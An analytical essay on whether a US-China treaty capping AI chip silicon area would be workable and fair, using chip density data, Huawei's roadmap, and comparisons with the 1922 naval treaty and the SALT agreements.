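Without the rented chips, China's fleet has about 3.5 billion square millimetres of silicon and the computing power of 1.8 million H100s. ChinaTalk cites an Epoch AI total of 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, and CNAS cites an early-2025 Epoch AI estimate that the United States had 74 per cent of the world's compute. Together they give a rough American total of 15 million H100-equivalents, or some 12 billion square millimetres if the average American chip has the same computing power per square millimetre as an H100.

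That makes the American lead in computing power about 8 to 1, or about 5 to 1 if the rented chips count as China's. AI Frontiers gives a higher range, from 9 to 1 to 12 to 1, but warns that the public estimates behind any such number differ widely. The Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while SemiAnalysis estimated 800,000.

On these figures, a stock ceiling above 12 billion square millimetres would limit neither country, and one between 3.5 and 12 billion would limit only the United States. At 3.5 billion, the United States could keep about two million B200s, equivalent to 5.1 million H100s. The ratio of US to Chinese computing power would fall from 8:1 to 2.8:1, and China would not have to give up any chips.

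The ceiling used in earlier comparisons, 814 million square millimetres, would tightly constrain both states. China would have to retire more than three quarters of its silicon, but it could choose which chips to keep. If it kept its smuggled Nvidia chips and its H800s (a version of the H100 made for China) and filled the rest of its allowance with 910Cs, it would have about 800,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 510,000 if it used only Ascend 950s. An American allowance filled with B300s would then provide about twice as much computing power as China's, rather than 3.2 times as much.

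China could do this only if it declared chips that entered the country in breach of US law and the United States accepted them as lawful holdings. Both governments would find that awkward to negotiate. Without the smuggled chips, the ratio would return to about 2.9 to 1.

### How stock and flow caps count imported and rented chips

Under a flow cap, China would keep its Nvidia chips and its TSMC-made Ascends, and the United States would keep a fleet eight times as powerful, so equal additions would close the gap only slowly. A stock cap would count those chips, but it would also need a rule for unpackaged dies. Patel and colleagues describe a stockpile of these, a "die bank," at Huawei, which had more processor dies than memory to go with them. Inspectors who counted only finished chips would miss it.

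New chips raise a different problem, because most of the American fleet is made in Taiwan. A flow cap that counted silicon against the state where it was produced would limit SMIC but leave most American supply unrestricted. The treaty would instead have to count chips against the designer's country or the buyer's. If it counted them against the designer's, every Nvidia chip sold to China would use up part of the American allowance, which would give American firms good reason to sell none there.

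The H200 shows how much that choice matters. The 850,000 that CNAS thinks China could buy under the January 2026 rule would total about 690 million square millimetres. That is equivalent to half of Huawei's output for the year by area and nearly all of it by computing power. Actual deliveries are much less clear. AI Frontiers reported in April that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s, but CNAS had reported in January that Chinese customs had told agents the chips could not enter, and that officials had told companies to buy them only when necessary. ChinaTalk left the orders out of its total because they seemed to be in "regulatory limbo".

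H200s would add to China's fleet if it were below its ceiling. At the ceiling, each one could replace an H20 and do almost seven times the work in the same area. A binding area cap would therefore make American chips more valuable to China and give Washington's export licences more influence over how much compute China could fit under the cap.

Rented chips are harder to assign to a state. If the treaty counted chips by location, either state could escape the cap by putting chips in third countries. If it counted them by use, rented chips would add about 700 million square millimetres to China's total. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates remote access could supply a quarter of China's computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. ChinaTalk's figures already imply a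 share of more than a third.

The US rule of November 2026 may shrink that share. It requires a licence above a total of 12 million TPP per data centre, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That threshold equals about 750 H100s, or a little over 600,000 square millimetres of silicon. The limit also applies to linked data centres and to access through intermediaries, and it can cover chips installed before the rule existed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) notes one exemption, for commercial recommender systems such as those online shops use. If Washington refused most licences, China could lose up to a third of the computing power it now uses, with no change in the silicon it owns.

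Beijing has threatened to retaliate against new US restrictions on AI chips and says they go against understandings between the two leaders, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. The dispute matters for the model because the silicon area the laggard can obtain depends partly on what the leader will sell or rent to it. Some in Washington want to manage the ratio of American to Chinese compute openly. AI Frontiers describes a proposal by John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, to approve chip exports only while American data-centre compute is at least ten times China's. The article itself suggests a target of 8 or 9 to 1. By either standard, an equal-area ceiling low enough to bring the ratio down to 3 to 1 would be a large American concession, even though the United States would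 still have more compute.

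## How the gap changes once area is capped

A state at its ceiling can increase its computing power only by getting more work out of each square millimetre of silicon. Chip designers already try to do that, but they also make products faster by using more silicon. Nvidia's B200 has 2.3 times the TPP of the H100 and 2.1 times the die area. A company with space in its data centre gets the whole 2.3-fold gain, whereas a state at its ceiling would get only about a tenth more computing power. According to Epoch AI, TSMC plans packages with 5.5 times the area of its largest single exposure in 2026 and 14 times in 2028. An area cap would remove much of the reason for larger packages, except to hold more memory. Both states would put more money into denser nodes, better architecture and stacked dies, much as limits on missile launchers pushed the superpowers towards several warheads per missile.

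### Replacing chips under a stock cap

Suppose the United States has filled an allowance of 814 million square millimetres with about 479,000 B300s. Replacing each one with a Rubin would raise its computing power from 1.6 million H100-equivalents to 4.2 million on the same area.

A Rubin does 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second and a B300 does 13,500 trillion, so replacing a B300 with a Rubin adds 21,500 trillion. Without a cap, the owner could keep the B300 running and gain 35,000 trillion. The cap therefore cuts the gain from a new Rubin by nearly 40 per cent. The cut is larger when the new chip is only slightly better than the old one, and few owners would pay to replace H100s with B200s for a tenth more computing power.

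If a stock cap were set at the 12 billion square millimetres the United States already holds, the country could still increase its computing power by replacing its chips. Refilling that area with Rubins would take about seven million packages and raise the total from about 15 million to about 62 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia would need around fourteen months to make those packages at its 2026 rate, if every chip were a Rubin and went to an American user.

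China could also gain from replacing old chips. Ascend 950s with the same total silicon area as its current H20s would supply 3.4 times the computing power, though the version Huawei makes most of has slower memory. Inspectors in both countries would have to watch the old dies being destroyed, because otherwise a state could sell them abroad and rent them back.

### Density on the two paths

TSMC's next nodes add less density than its last ones did. Ahmad and Wagner calculate a combined 460.2 million transistors per square millimetre for AMD's MI450X, an AI processor with an N2 die stacked on an N3P die. N3P has about 224 million, which implies about 236 million for N2. TSMC aims to start production on A16, its 1.6-nanometre-class node, by 2028, and on A14 by 2029. Epoch AI expects Feynman, Nvidia's 2028 generation, to reach more than 500 million with two layers of A16, or a little over 250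 million per layer, about 12 per cent above N3P. A16 also moves the power wiring to the back of the wafer, which leaves more room for signal wires on the front.

SMIC also has a few ways left to increase density. Ahmad and Wagner sketch an N+4 node in which each row of cells has room for four of the finest wires instead of five. The cell height would fall from 228 to 198 nanometres and the gate pitch from 57 to 54, giving 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre, about the same as TSMC's N5. For N+5, they assume that SMIC moves power wiring and some transistor contacts to the back of the wafer. The cell height would then be 170 nanometres and the gate pitch 53, giving 163.6 million transistors per square millimetre.

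N+5 would need new steps for thinning the wafer and aligning its back with its front, and Ahmad and Wagner expect it to cost far more than a leading-edge node of similar density. They think shrinking a single layer makes less and less sense for SMIC beyond N+5. The N+4 and N+5 designs they describe are theoretical, and SMIC has not confirmed either.

If both companies keep to these paths, TSMC's advantage per layer would be about 2.0 times in 2026 and 1.8 times in 2028. Epoch AI rounds this to a twofold gap that lasts until 2030. Density alone would therefore do little to widen or narrow the gap, and any change would come mostly from chip design and stacking.

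### Huawei's roadmap per square millimetre

Huawei updated its Ascend chip plans in September 2026. Its rotating chairman, David Wang, said the 960DT would launch in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The 960DT date is three quarters earlier than planned. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap* gives the 960DT 4,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second and the 960PR 8,000 trillion, twice what Huawei had announced for the 960PR a year before. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 960* lists 14,000 trillion for the Ascend 970 in 2028 and 28,000 trillion for the Ascend 980 in 2029, figures it says Huawei calls preliminary.

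Huawei announces speed per chip, but under an area cap the relevant measure is speed per unit of silicon area. Epoch AI says that SMIC makes the compute dies for both the 950 and the 960 on its N+3 process and will probably move to N+4, which is only about 20 per cent denser, for the 970. It concludes that most of the planned gains must come from larger dies, more dies per package, or both. The next table shows compute per area for two assumed amounts of silicon, equal to four and eight of the Ascend 950's 400-square-millimetre dies.

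| Chip | Planned launch | TPP | TPP per mm² with 1,600 mm² | TPP per mm² with 3,200 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 960PR | late 2027 | 32,000 | 20 | 10 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 56,000 | 35 | 18 |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 112,000 | 70 | 35 |

The Ascend 950 scores 10 on performance per square millimetre. If the Ascend 980 has 1,600 square millimetres of silicon, it would do twice as much work per square millimetre as Nvidia's B300, on a node no denser than the B300's unless SMIC has N+5 ready by then. The larger area is more plausible, and it would put Huawei at about the B300's level in 2029. Even at 70, the Ascend 980 would be below the 82 of Rubin, which Nvidia planned to ship three years earlier.

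Some of the planned gain also depends on low precision. The Ascend 950 does 4-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 8-bit, and the 970 and 980 would do 4-bit nearly four times as fast as 8-bit. About half of the rise in TPP from the 950 to the 980 comes from that change, so a developer who needs 8-bit arithmetic would not benefit from that half.

Until 2030, Huawei relies most on putting more silicon into each package, which an area cap would block. Nvidia does this too, but it can also move to denser nodes that Huawei cannot buy.

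### Folded chips and footprint

Huawei's longer-term answer is LogicFolding, which splits one block of logic across two or more layers. Huawei bonds the dies face to face and joins their copper contacts directly, so some signals travel a short vertical distance instead of crossing the die, which reduces delay and energy use. The first product to use it, the Kirin 9050 Pro phone processor, went on sale in September 2026.

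Global Times' *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026) repeats Huawei's claim that density rose from about 155 to 238 million transistors per square millimetre. Huawei gets 238 by dividing the transistors in both layers by the chip's footprint, the area it covers seen from above. Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* describes a teardown that found two dies of just over 120 square millimetres each, against 140 or more for the previous single die. The footprint shrank, but the total silicon area grew by 70 per cent. Dividing by the area of both layers gives a density of 119, nearly a quarter lower than the old chip's 155.

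Much of that drop comes from the lower die, which holds mostly cache and input-output circuits. The vertical connections through it take up about 8 per cent of its usable area. An analyst quoted in *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟 9050 Pro 裸片显微照首曝*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, thinks SMIC makes the upper die on N+3 and the lower one on the older N+2.

Huawei also says that the chip's AI block uses 66 per cent less power than its predecessor at the same speed. According to Tom's Hardware, that block now has 2.5 times as much silicon across the two dies and matches the old speed at 37 per cent of the old clock rate. The extra silicon nearly offsets the slower clock (2.5 × 0.37 is about 0.9), so much of the power saving may come from spreading the work over more silicon and running it slowly. A state short of area could not spare the silicon to do that.

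#### The roadmap to 2031

Huawei projects that its phone chips will reach 292 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint in 2030 and 400 million in 2031. Ahmad and Wagner convert these to 215 million and 295 million on the standard formula for logic cells. They multiply both figures by about 0.74 because Huawei's measure gives 155 million for a chip whose cells they measured at 113.4 million. AMD's MI450X already reaches 460.2 million per square millimetre of footprint on the standard formula. That figure is theoretical because it assumes the densest cells in both dies, and AMD has used the lower dies of an earlier processor for cache and input-output circuits.

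On Huawei's curve, density rises by about 5 per cent a year between 2026 and 2030, and then by 37 per cent in 2031. Two layers of SMIC's logic can reach a density of at most about 310 on Huawei's measure, so Epoch AI suggests that Huawei will spend the years to 2030 folding more of each chip. Huawei has not said how many layers it plans for 2031. The jump that year could come from a third layer, more complete folding, denser cells or better routing, and Ahmad and Wagner add that China might have some EUV lithography by then. TrendForce reports that a Huawei paper forecasts three or more active layers per package over the next decade.

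AI processors come later in this plan because they are much harder to fold than phone chips. Epoch AI expects the first folded Ascend, the 990, in 2030. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) reports that the 970 and 980 will have a new "Tao architecture", which might mean folding as early as 2028. But Huawei uses the term "tau scaling" for anything that shortens the time data spends moving or waiting, so the name may not refer to folding.

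Yield is one reason for the delay. At 0.3 defects per square centimetre, 30 per cent of 400-square-millimetre dies work, so if Huawei bonded untested dies, only 9 per cent of the pairs would have two good ones. Testing each die first would avoid most of that loss, but pairs that fail in bonding would still be lost.

#### What a cap would count

The Kirin 9050 Pro would use about 121 square millimetres of the allowance if only footprint counted, and 241 if every active layer counted. This choice would matter much more for AI processors. The table below applies the ceiling of 814 million square millimetres and assumes that each layer of a stacked chip does as much work as a flat chip does today.

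| Fleet, in H100-equivalents | Flat chips | Two layers, cap counts footprint | Two layers, cap counts every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, at the Ascend 950's 10 TPP per mm² per layer | 510,000 | 1.03 million | 510,000 |
| United States, at Rubin's 82 TPP per mm² per layer | 4.2 million | 8.5 million | 4.2 million |

If both states stack two layers, the ratio stays at about 8 to 1 under either rule. Under a footprint cap, the state that stacks first gains an advantage until the other catches up. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to stack logic in 2028, two years before Huawei, and the ratio could reach 16 to 1 during those two years. If the lagging state later stacked three layers to the leader's two, the gap would narrow. Both states could come to prefer a footprint cap for different reasons, and their computing power would then rise with every layer they added.

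Heat would keep the real gain below double. Two layers that each produced as much heat as the one in Huawei's Atlas 350 card would give off 1.5 watts per square millimetre of footprint, compared with 0.86 for the H100. TrendForce relays a warning that Huawei's method saves time, not energy, so using that time to raise the clock speed could increase power consumption.

The "applicable die area" of US export law would count both layers of a stacked chip. Drafters who borrowed it would still have to decide whether to count a lower die that is mostly cache. If they excluded it as memory, designers could move cache off the compute die and fill the space with arithmetic units. Nvidia is already doing something similar. It says that moving some control circuits into the bottom die of each memory stack will free 25 per cent more area on the compute die. A cap that ignored memory dies would not count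 those circuits.

### Export controls on chipmaking tools

The density gap lasts mainly because the United States and its allies stop China from buying EUV machines. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to make its own before 2030, and thinks that until then SMIC can get past a 5-nanometre-class process only with increasingly complex multi-patterning. McGuire thinks this limit explains why Huawei's chips have stopped improving.

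The controls have less effect on stacking. Epoch AI finds that most of the machines that align, bond and polish the dies are not under export control. Washington does restrict the tools that fill the vertical connections with metal and some of the tools that etch them. Epoch AI thinks those restrictions will matter most when Huawei tries to raise yields or go beyond two layers. Besi, a Dutch maker of bonding machines, made 45 per cent of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27 per cent in the first half of that year. Epoch AI treats this as a noisy signal that Chinese firms are buying bonders while they can.

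China can also spread its existing process nodes to more foundries. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong, another Chinese foundry, on government orders. That would help China make more silicon, but it would not raise the compute per area of a fleet already at its area cap.

Under an area cap, Washington could use export controls on chipmaking tools to limit China's computing power without breaking the treaty. Under an equal-compute cap, the same controls would only raise China's costs, since China could make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Beijing would therefore have good reason to demand looser tool controls in exchange for accepting an area cap, and Washington would have equally good reason to refuse, because each machine it released could increase the computing power China fits under the cap.

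### How fast the laggard would have to improve

McGuire projected a seventeenfold gap per chip by late 2027, or about half that per square millimetre. The projection relied on Huawei's 2025 roadmap, in which the Ascend 960 was due only at the end of 2027. If the 960PR arrives on its new date with the speed Huawei promises, Rubin would be 4.4 times as powerful per chip. However, Huawei concedes that it cannot make enough chips to meet demand in China, so the launch date is a poor guide to when the 960PR would be in use in large numbers.

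Other signs that China is catching up are weaker. IT之家 cites an estimate by the research firm Bernstein that the Kirin 9050 Pro cut Huawei's lag behind Apple in phone chips from about four years to three. Epoch AI thinks Chinese AI developers could help Huawei improve its software by finding faults in it, as American developers do for Nvidia. An area cap would not prevent this, and better software could let China get more work from the chips it already has.

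Huawei's latest generation of chips barely raised compute per area, and Epoch AI expects the company to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

The rate of progress that China needs follows from the starting ratio. If both states refill their allowances with their newest chips, then:

years to parity = ln(starting ratio) ÷ ln(laggard's yearly growth ÷ leader's yearly growth)

Growth here means the factor by which compute per area rises each year. Nvidia went from 6.0 TPP per square millimetre with the A100 in 2020 to about 82 with Rubin in 2026, or about 1.5 times a year. Starting from Rubin's lead of 8.2 to 1 over the Ascend 950, China would need the following growth to reach parity:

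| Leader's yearly growth | Laggard's growth for parity in ten years | Laggard's growth for parity in five years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 1.2 times | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 1.5 times | 1.9 | 2.3 |

Huawei's roadmap to 2029 implies growth of about 1.9 times a year if the Ascend 980 has 1,600 square millimetres of compute dies, and 1.5 times if it has 3,200. In the first case, China would reach parity after nearly nine years if Huawei kept up the pace long after its published plans end. In the second, it would never catch up if Nvidia kept its past rate. China's chances would improve if Nvidia slowed down, which is possible because TSMC's gains per layer are shrinking and Nvidia has already taken some of the easy gains from low-precision arithmetic.

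China could prefer an area cap to a compute cap with a fixed ratio without reaching parity, but the date of signing matters. If China chose the area cap over a fixed ratio of 3.2 to 1 and Rubins then filled the American allowance, it would need about four years to get back to 3.2 to 1, with its compute growing 1.9-fold a year and America's 1.5-fold. If the two states signed after the Rubins were in place, when the fixed ratio on offer was 8.2 to 1, China would start to gain from the area cap in the first year.

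Caps might also help China even if it didn't catch up, as long as it had room under its ceiling. If both ceilings were set at the American stock of 12 billion square millimetres, China could add silicon for about six years at Huawei's 2026 output. If it added only Ascend 950s, it would then have about 7 million H100-equivalents, while a United States that had refilled its allowance with Rubins would have 62 million. That ratio of nearly 9 to 1 is slightly worse for China than today's 8 to 1, but without a treaty, six more years of production at 2026 rates would take the ratio to about 19 to 1.

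## What states have accepted when their weapons were unequal

Defenders of an area cap say that a state behind in technology may accept no other unit as fair. Past treaties between rivals with unequal weapons offer a partial test of that claim. In 1922 Japan accepted a smaller fleet than Britain or the United States. In 1972 the Soviet Union accepted limits that allowed it more missile launchers while the Americans kept better missiles. Two years later the two countries agreed on equal numbers, but the pressure for equality had come mainly from the US Senate, on the side with the better missiles.

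| Agreement | Who led | What it counted | Ceilings | Who gained | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Britain and the United States, in fleet size and shipbuilding | Tons of warship | 5 to 5 to 3 for Britain, the United States and Japan | Japan, while it could not afford a race; the other two kept larger fleets | Until the end of 1936, after Japan gave notice |
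| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | United States, in warheads, accuracy and bombers | Missile launchers | 1,710 American, 2,358 Soviet | Both at first, then the Soviet Union as its missiles improved | Five years, then informally |
| Vladivostok, 1974, and SALT II, 1979 | United States in accuracy and warheads, Soviet Union in payload | Launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400 each | Disputed; American critics said the Soviet Union | Never ratified; the United States dropped it in 1986 |

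### Three Japanese tons for every five American

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships they could barely afford. Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington in November 1921 by proposing that they scrap most of the new ships and set the sizes of their navies in proportion to existing strength. The treaty they signed with France and Italy on 6 February 1922 capped each navy's total tonnage of capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and Britain were each allowed 525,000 tons, and Japan was allowed 315,000, or 60 per cent as much. The treaty limited aircraft carriers in the same ratio, with 135,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 81,000 for Japan.

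The drafters had to choose how to measure a ship's tonnage. They used "standard displacement", the weight of a ship ready for sea with its crew and ammunition but without fuel or spare water for the boilers. Leaving out fuel suited the Americans and the British, whose ships had farther to sail.

Japan had asked for 70 per cent. Its planners believed that an attacking fleet needed about one and a half times the defender's strength. With Japan at 70 per cent, the American fleet would be 1.43 times as large (10 ÷ 7), just under that margin. At 60 per cent it would be 1.67 times as large, well over it. The delegations also argued about how to count existing strength. The Americans included unfinished ships in proportion to the work done on them, which put Japan near 60 per cent, while the Japanese preferred a count that gave them 70.

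Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, who led the Japanese delegation, accepted 60 per cent because he thought Japan would lose an open race against a country with far more steel and money. The navy was already taking about a third of the Japanese government's budget. Japan also got a promise from the United States and Britain not to build new fortifications or naval bases in most of their western Pacific possessions, including Guam, the Philippines and Hong Kong, and made the same promise for its outlying islands. An American fleet would therefore have had trouble operating near Japan, an advantage that the tonnage figures didn't measure. The American negotiators knew how hard they could press, because US codebreakers had read Tokyo's instructions to fall back to 60 per cent if necessary.

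After the treaty capped one kind of ship, states competed in building others. The treaty limited a cruiser to 10,000 tons but set no limit on the number of cruisers, so all the large navies built them. Japanese designers worked especially hard to fit more guns and speed into each ton, and several of their heavy cruisers exceeded the limit, which the other signatories could not check. The London treaty of 1930 capped cruisers, destroyers and submarines but exempted most ships of up to 600 tons. Japan designed a class of torpedo boats to fit that exemption and gave them the weapons of a larger ship, and in 1934 one of them, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm. An area cap would similarly reward packing more computing power into each unit of silicon, though the denser chips would run hotter.

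The London treaty extended the 60 per cent ratio to heavy cruisers, although it gave Japan 70 per cent in light cruisers and equality in submarines. Japanese officers who had opposed the ratio since 1922 treated it as a national humiliation. In talks in 1934, Japan asked for a "common upper limit", the same total for every major navy, and Britain and the United States refused. Japan gave the required two years' notice to end the Washington treaty on 29 December 1934, and the treaty expired on 31 December 1936. By then Japan had also seized Manchuria and left the League of Nations, so resentment of the ratio cannot fully explain the decision.

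The naval treaty gives defenders of the cap some support, since Japan, the laggard, accepted an openly unequal ceiling, came to resent it and left. But Japan asked for equal tonnage, not a different unit, and a ton of warship was worth roughly the same in all three navies. The nearest modern equivalent of its demand is an equal cap on computing power, measured in TPP.

### More launchers for the side with fewer warheads

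The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union began in 1969 and produced two agreements in May 1972. One was a treaty with equal limits on missile defenses. The other, the Interim Agreement, limited the launchers of two kinds of long-range missile, intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in underground silos and submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs). The figures come from the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*:

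| Launchers | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM silos | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| SLBM tubes at the base level | 656 | 740 |
| SLBM tubes at most | 710 | 950 |
| Total at the base level | 1,710 | 2,358 |

A state could go from the base level of submarine tubes to the maximum only by dismantling an equal number of older launchers, so its total stayed the same. The Soviet Union could therefore have 38 per cent more launchers than the United States. (A Pentagon history gives the American maximum as 744 tubes. The 710 fits the rule better, because the difference from 656 is exactly the 54 old Titan missiles that the United States could trade in.)

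The agreement left out the weapons in which the United States was ahead. American engineers had developed the multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle (MIRV), which lets one missile drop several warheads on separate targets. The United States also had more than twice as many strategic warheads as the Soviet Union, about three times as many long-range bombers, and more accurate missiles. According to *SALT II*, a chapter of the U.S. Department of Defense's official history, the higher Soviet ceiling was meant to keep the two arsenals roughly equivalent despite the American lead in technology.

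A silicon treaty on this model would allow China more chip area than the United States. China would need three to eight times the American area to match American computing power, far beyond the Soviet margin of 38 per cent. Moscow accepted a smaller margin partly because the agreement did not stop it from improving its missiles, and it began to deploy its own MIRVs in the mid-1970s. It then had both the extra launchers and much of the technology they were meant to offset. If the United States compensated China for today's gap with a fixed amount of extra area, China could likewise improve its chips and keep the extra area.

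Moscow evidently did not need equal numbers to sign, and it was Washington that objected to the unequal ones. The limits Moscow accepted allowed it more weapons than Washington and did not restrict their quality, which is closer to a weighted ceiling than to an equal-area cap.

### Equal totals and unequal payloads

Many senators disliked the higher Soviet ceilings. Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who favored strong defense budgets, added an amendment to the resolution with which Congress approved the Interim Agreement in September 1972. It called for the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit the United States to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. Jackson had leverage because a treaty would need the votes of two thirds of the Senate. Nixon let him choose the general who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the talks.

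In autumn 1972, according to the U.S. Department of Defense history, officials considered three levels for equal totals of launchers and bombers: about 2,200 (the American level), 2,500 (the Soviet level) and about 1,500 (a deep cut). Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, thought the Soviet level would be the easiest to negotiate, but he doubted that Congress would pay to build up to it. He also doubted that Moscow would accept the American level, because only the Soviet Union would have to make cuts. A silicon ceiling between the Chinese and American stocks would raise the same difficulty, because only the United States would have to give anything up.

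In August 1974, Kissinger tried to revive the SALT I bargain by suggesting that the United States offer the Soviets an edge in total launchers in return for an American edge in launchers with MIRVs. James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, rejected the idea. In November, near Vladivostok, President Gerald Ford and Leonid Brezhnev agreed on equal limits of 2,400 delivery vehicles (missile launchers and heavy bombers) for each side, of which 1,320 could carry multiple warheads. Brezhnev stopped insisting that the count include American aircraft based in Europe, and Ford gave up demanding cuts in the largest Soviet missiles.

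SALT II, which President Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979, kept those limits and lowered the total to 2,250 by the end of 1981. At signing, the Soviet Union declared 2,504 delivery vehicles and the United States 2,283, so the lower limit would have forced the Soviets to retire 254 and the Americans 33. The limit on systems with multiple warheads forced neither side to retire any, since the United States had about 1,050 and the Soviet Union about 750, and both could keep adding warheads under the equal limits.

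#### The throw-weight complaint

Throw-weight is the payload a missile can carry, including its warheads and the equipment that releases them. A missile with more throw-weight can carry more warheads, or larger ones. The Soviet SS-18 had a throw-weight of about 8,800 kilograms, while the American Minuteman III had about 1,150. Each counted as one launcher with multiple warheads.

SALT II let the Soviet Union keep 308 of its heaviest missiles and let the United States build none of that size. With ten warheads each, they could deliver 3,080 warheads, nearly three for each of the 1,054 American silos. American officials feared that a Soviet surprise attack could destroy most of their land-based missiles. Schlesinger had argued since the start of the talks that equal numbers of launchers, or even of warheads, would not make the United States safe unless the two sides also had roughly equal throw-weight.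 He called this standard "essential equivalence".

The complaint closely resembles the one against equal area, with launchers corresponding to square millimetres and throw-weight to computing power. The SS-18 carried 7.7 times as much as a Minuteman III, which is close to Rubin's 8.2-fold advantage over the Ascend 950 in compute per area. The gap between the two sides' entire missile forces was smaller. When they exchanged data in 1990, Soviet ballistic missiles had a total throw-weight of about 6,600 tonnes and American ones about 2,400, a ratio of 2.8 to 1. The B300's advantage over the Ascend 950 is 3.2 to 1.

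In this comparison, China is in the position of the United States in the 1970s, which got less out of each unit the treaty counted. The United States signed anyway, partly because it was ahead in other ways. Officials in Schlesinger's department expected that better guidance would eventually make large payloads unnecessary, because a warhead that lands closer to a silo can be smaller. China can similarly offset weaker chips with better software and more efficient training methods, but the United States can use both too.

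Schlesinger's complaint also shows why governments choose a poor unit. Each side could count the other's launchers without entering its territory, because satellites could photograph silos and submarines, but had to infer throw-weight from radio signals during test flights. Kissinger and his staff preferred launchers and warheads partly because Moscow would negotiate over them. Silicon area would be no easier to verify than TPP, since inspectors would have to enter data centres for either.

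Critics such as Paul Nitze, who had left the American delegation in 1974, made throw-weight a central argument against SALT II. In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote on the treaty, and the vote never took place. Both governments said they would broadly respect the limits, but President Ronald Reagan abandoned them in 1986. The next treaty to limit these weapons, START I, came in 1991, 17 years after Vladivostok. It also capped warheads and throw-weight, which Schlesinger had cared about. Its throw-weight ceiling of 3,600 tonnes for each side obliged the Soviet Union to cut its total by nearly half and left the United States room to grow.

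### Where chips differ from battleships and missiles

The 1922 treaty barred its signatories from selling warships to foreign navies. A similar rule for AI processors would be very hard to enforce, because they are commercial goods that companies buy, rent and resell across borders. A chip cap would also reduce Nvidia's sales and the computing capacity of American firms that do no military work, so it would face opponents that Hughes and Kissinger did not have.

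In the earlier cases, the leading state built its ships and missiles on its own soil, while the United States gets most of its AI silicon from Taiwan. The nearest Cold War equivalent was the Soviet demand to count American aircraft in Europe, which Brezhnev eventually dropped. Taiwan would be harder to set aside because Beijing claims the island as Chinese territory and could object to any clause that treated TSMC's output as part of the American allowance.

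The leader also controls much of the laggard's access to better tools. Western governments restricted machinery exports to the Soviet Union too, but Soviet factories could build a heavy missile without Western help. SMIC cannot yet replace the EUV machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The United States built small missiles largely by choice. Schlesinger told Ford that the Minuteman carried small warheads to signal that it was not aimed at Soviet silos, and Carter approved the much larger MX missile shortly before he signed SALT II. China did not choose to have less dense chips, so it would have a stronger grievance than Schlesinger had.

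Both superpowers could also tolerate a modest inequality in nuclear weapons because a state that can destroy its enemy after absorbing a first strike gains little from more warheads. No one has identified a comparable amount of computing power beyond which more would stop mattering. A state with less computing power may therefore mind a given ratio more than a state with fewer missiles did.

### What Beijing has said about parity and limits

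China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 states that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size or strength, and opposes technological monopolies. Foreign minister Wang Yi said on 23 October 2026 that China and the United States should together discuss rules that apply worldwide (Global Times, *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026). In November, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning urged countries not to form exclusive groups in AI (UA.News, *China urges against blocs in AI development*). An equal cap in any unit could fit the claim to equal rights, but an equal cap on silicon area would fit it much less well if it held China to a third or an eighth of American computing power.

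China's government has shown little enthusiasm for slowing AI at all. After the heads of leading American AI companies called for a slower pace in September 2026, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied on 14 September that fear-mongering would only disrupt global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He was milder the next day, saying that China puts equal emphasis on development and security, takes the risks seriously, and wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026).

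Chinese commentators were blunter about American motives. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quoted experts who saw both the calls to slow down and the calls to press on as ways of containing China and preserving American dominance. A state newspaper chose these experts, so the article shows which argument Beijing was happy to see in print but doesn't establish official policy. An area cap that left the United States several times ahead would be open to the same suspicion.

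Senior advisers repeated the point after the November summit. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports that Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said at a Hong Kong forum in December that "development is paramount". He wanted restrictions to apply to systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Such restrictions would govern how systems behave without limiting the amount of hardware.

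#### Nuclear talks with larger powers

China's record on nuclear weapons is the best evidence of how it treats numerical limits when it is behind. Since 2019 it has refused to join three-way arms talks with the United States and Russia. Guo has called the request unreasonable and unrealistic, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Face à Trump et Poutine, Xi Jinping réclame la destruction totale* (2026). China points to the gap in arsenals and proposes instead that the nuclear powers promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

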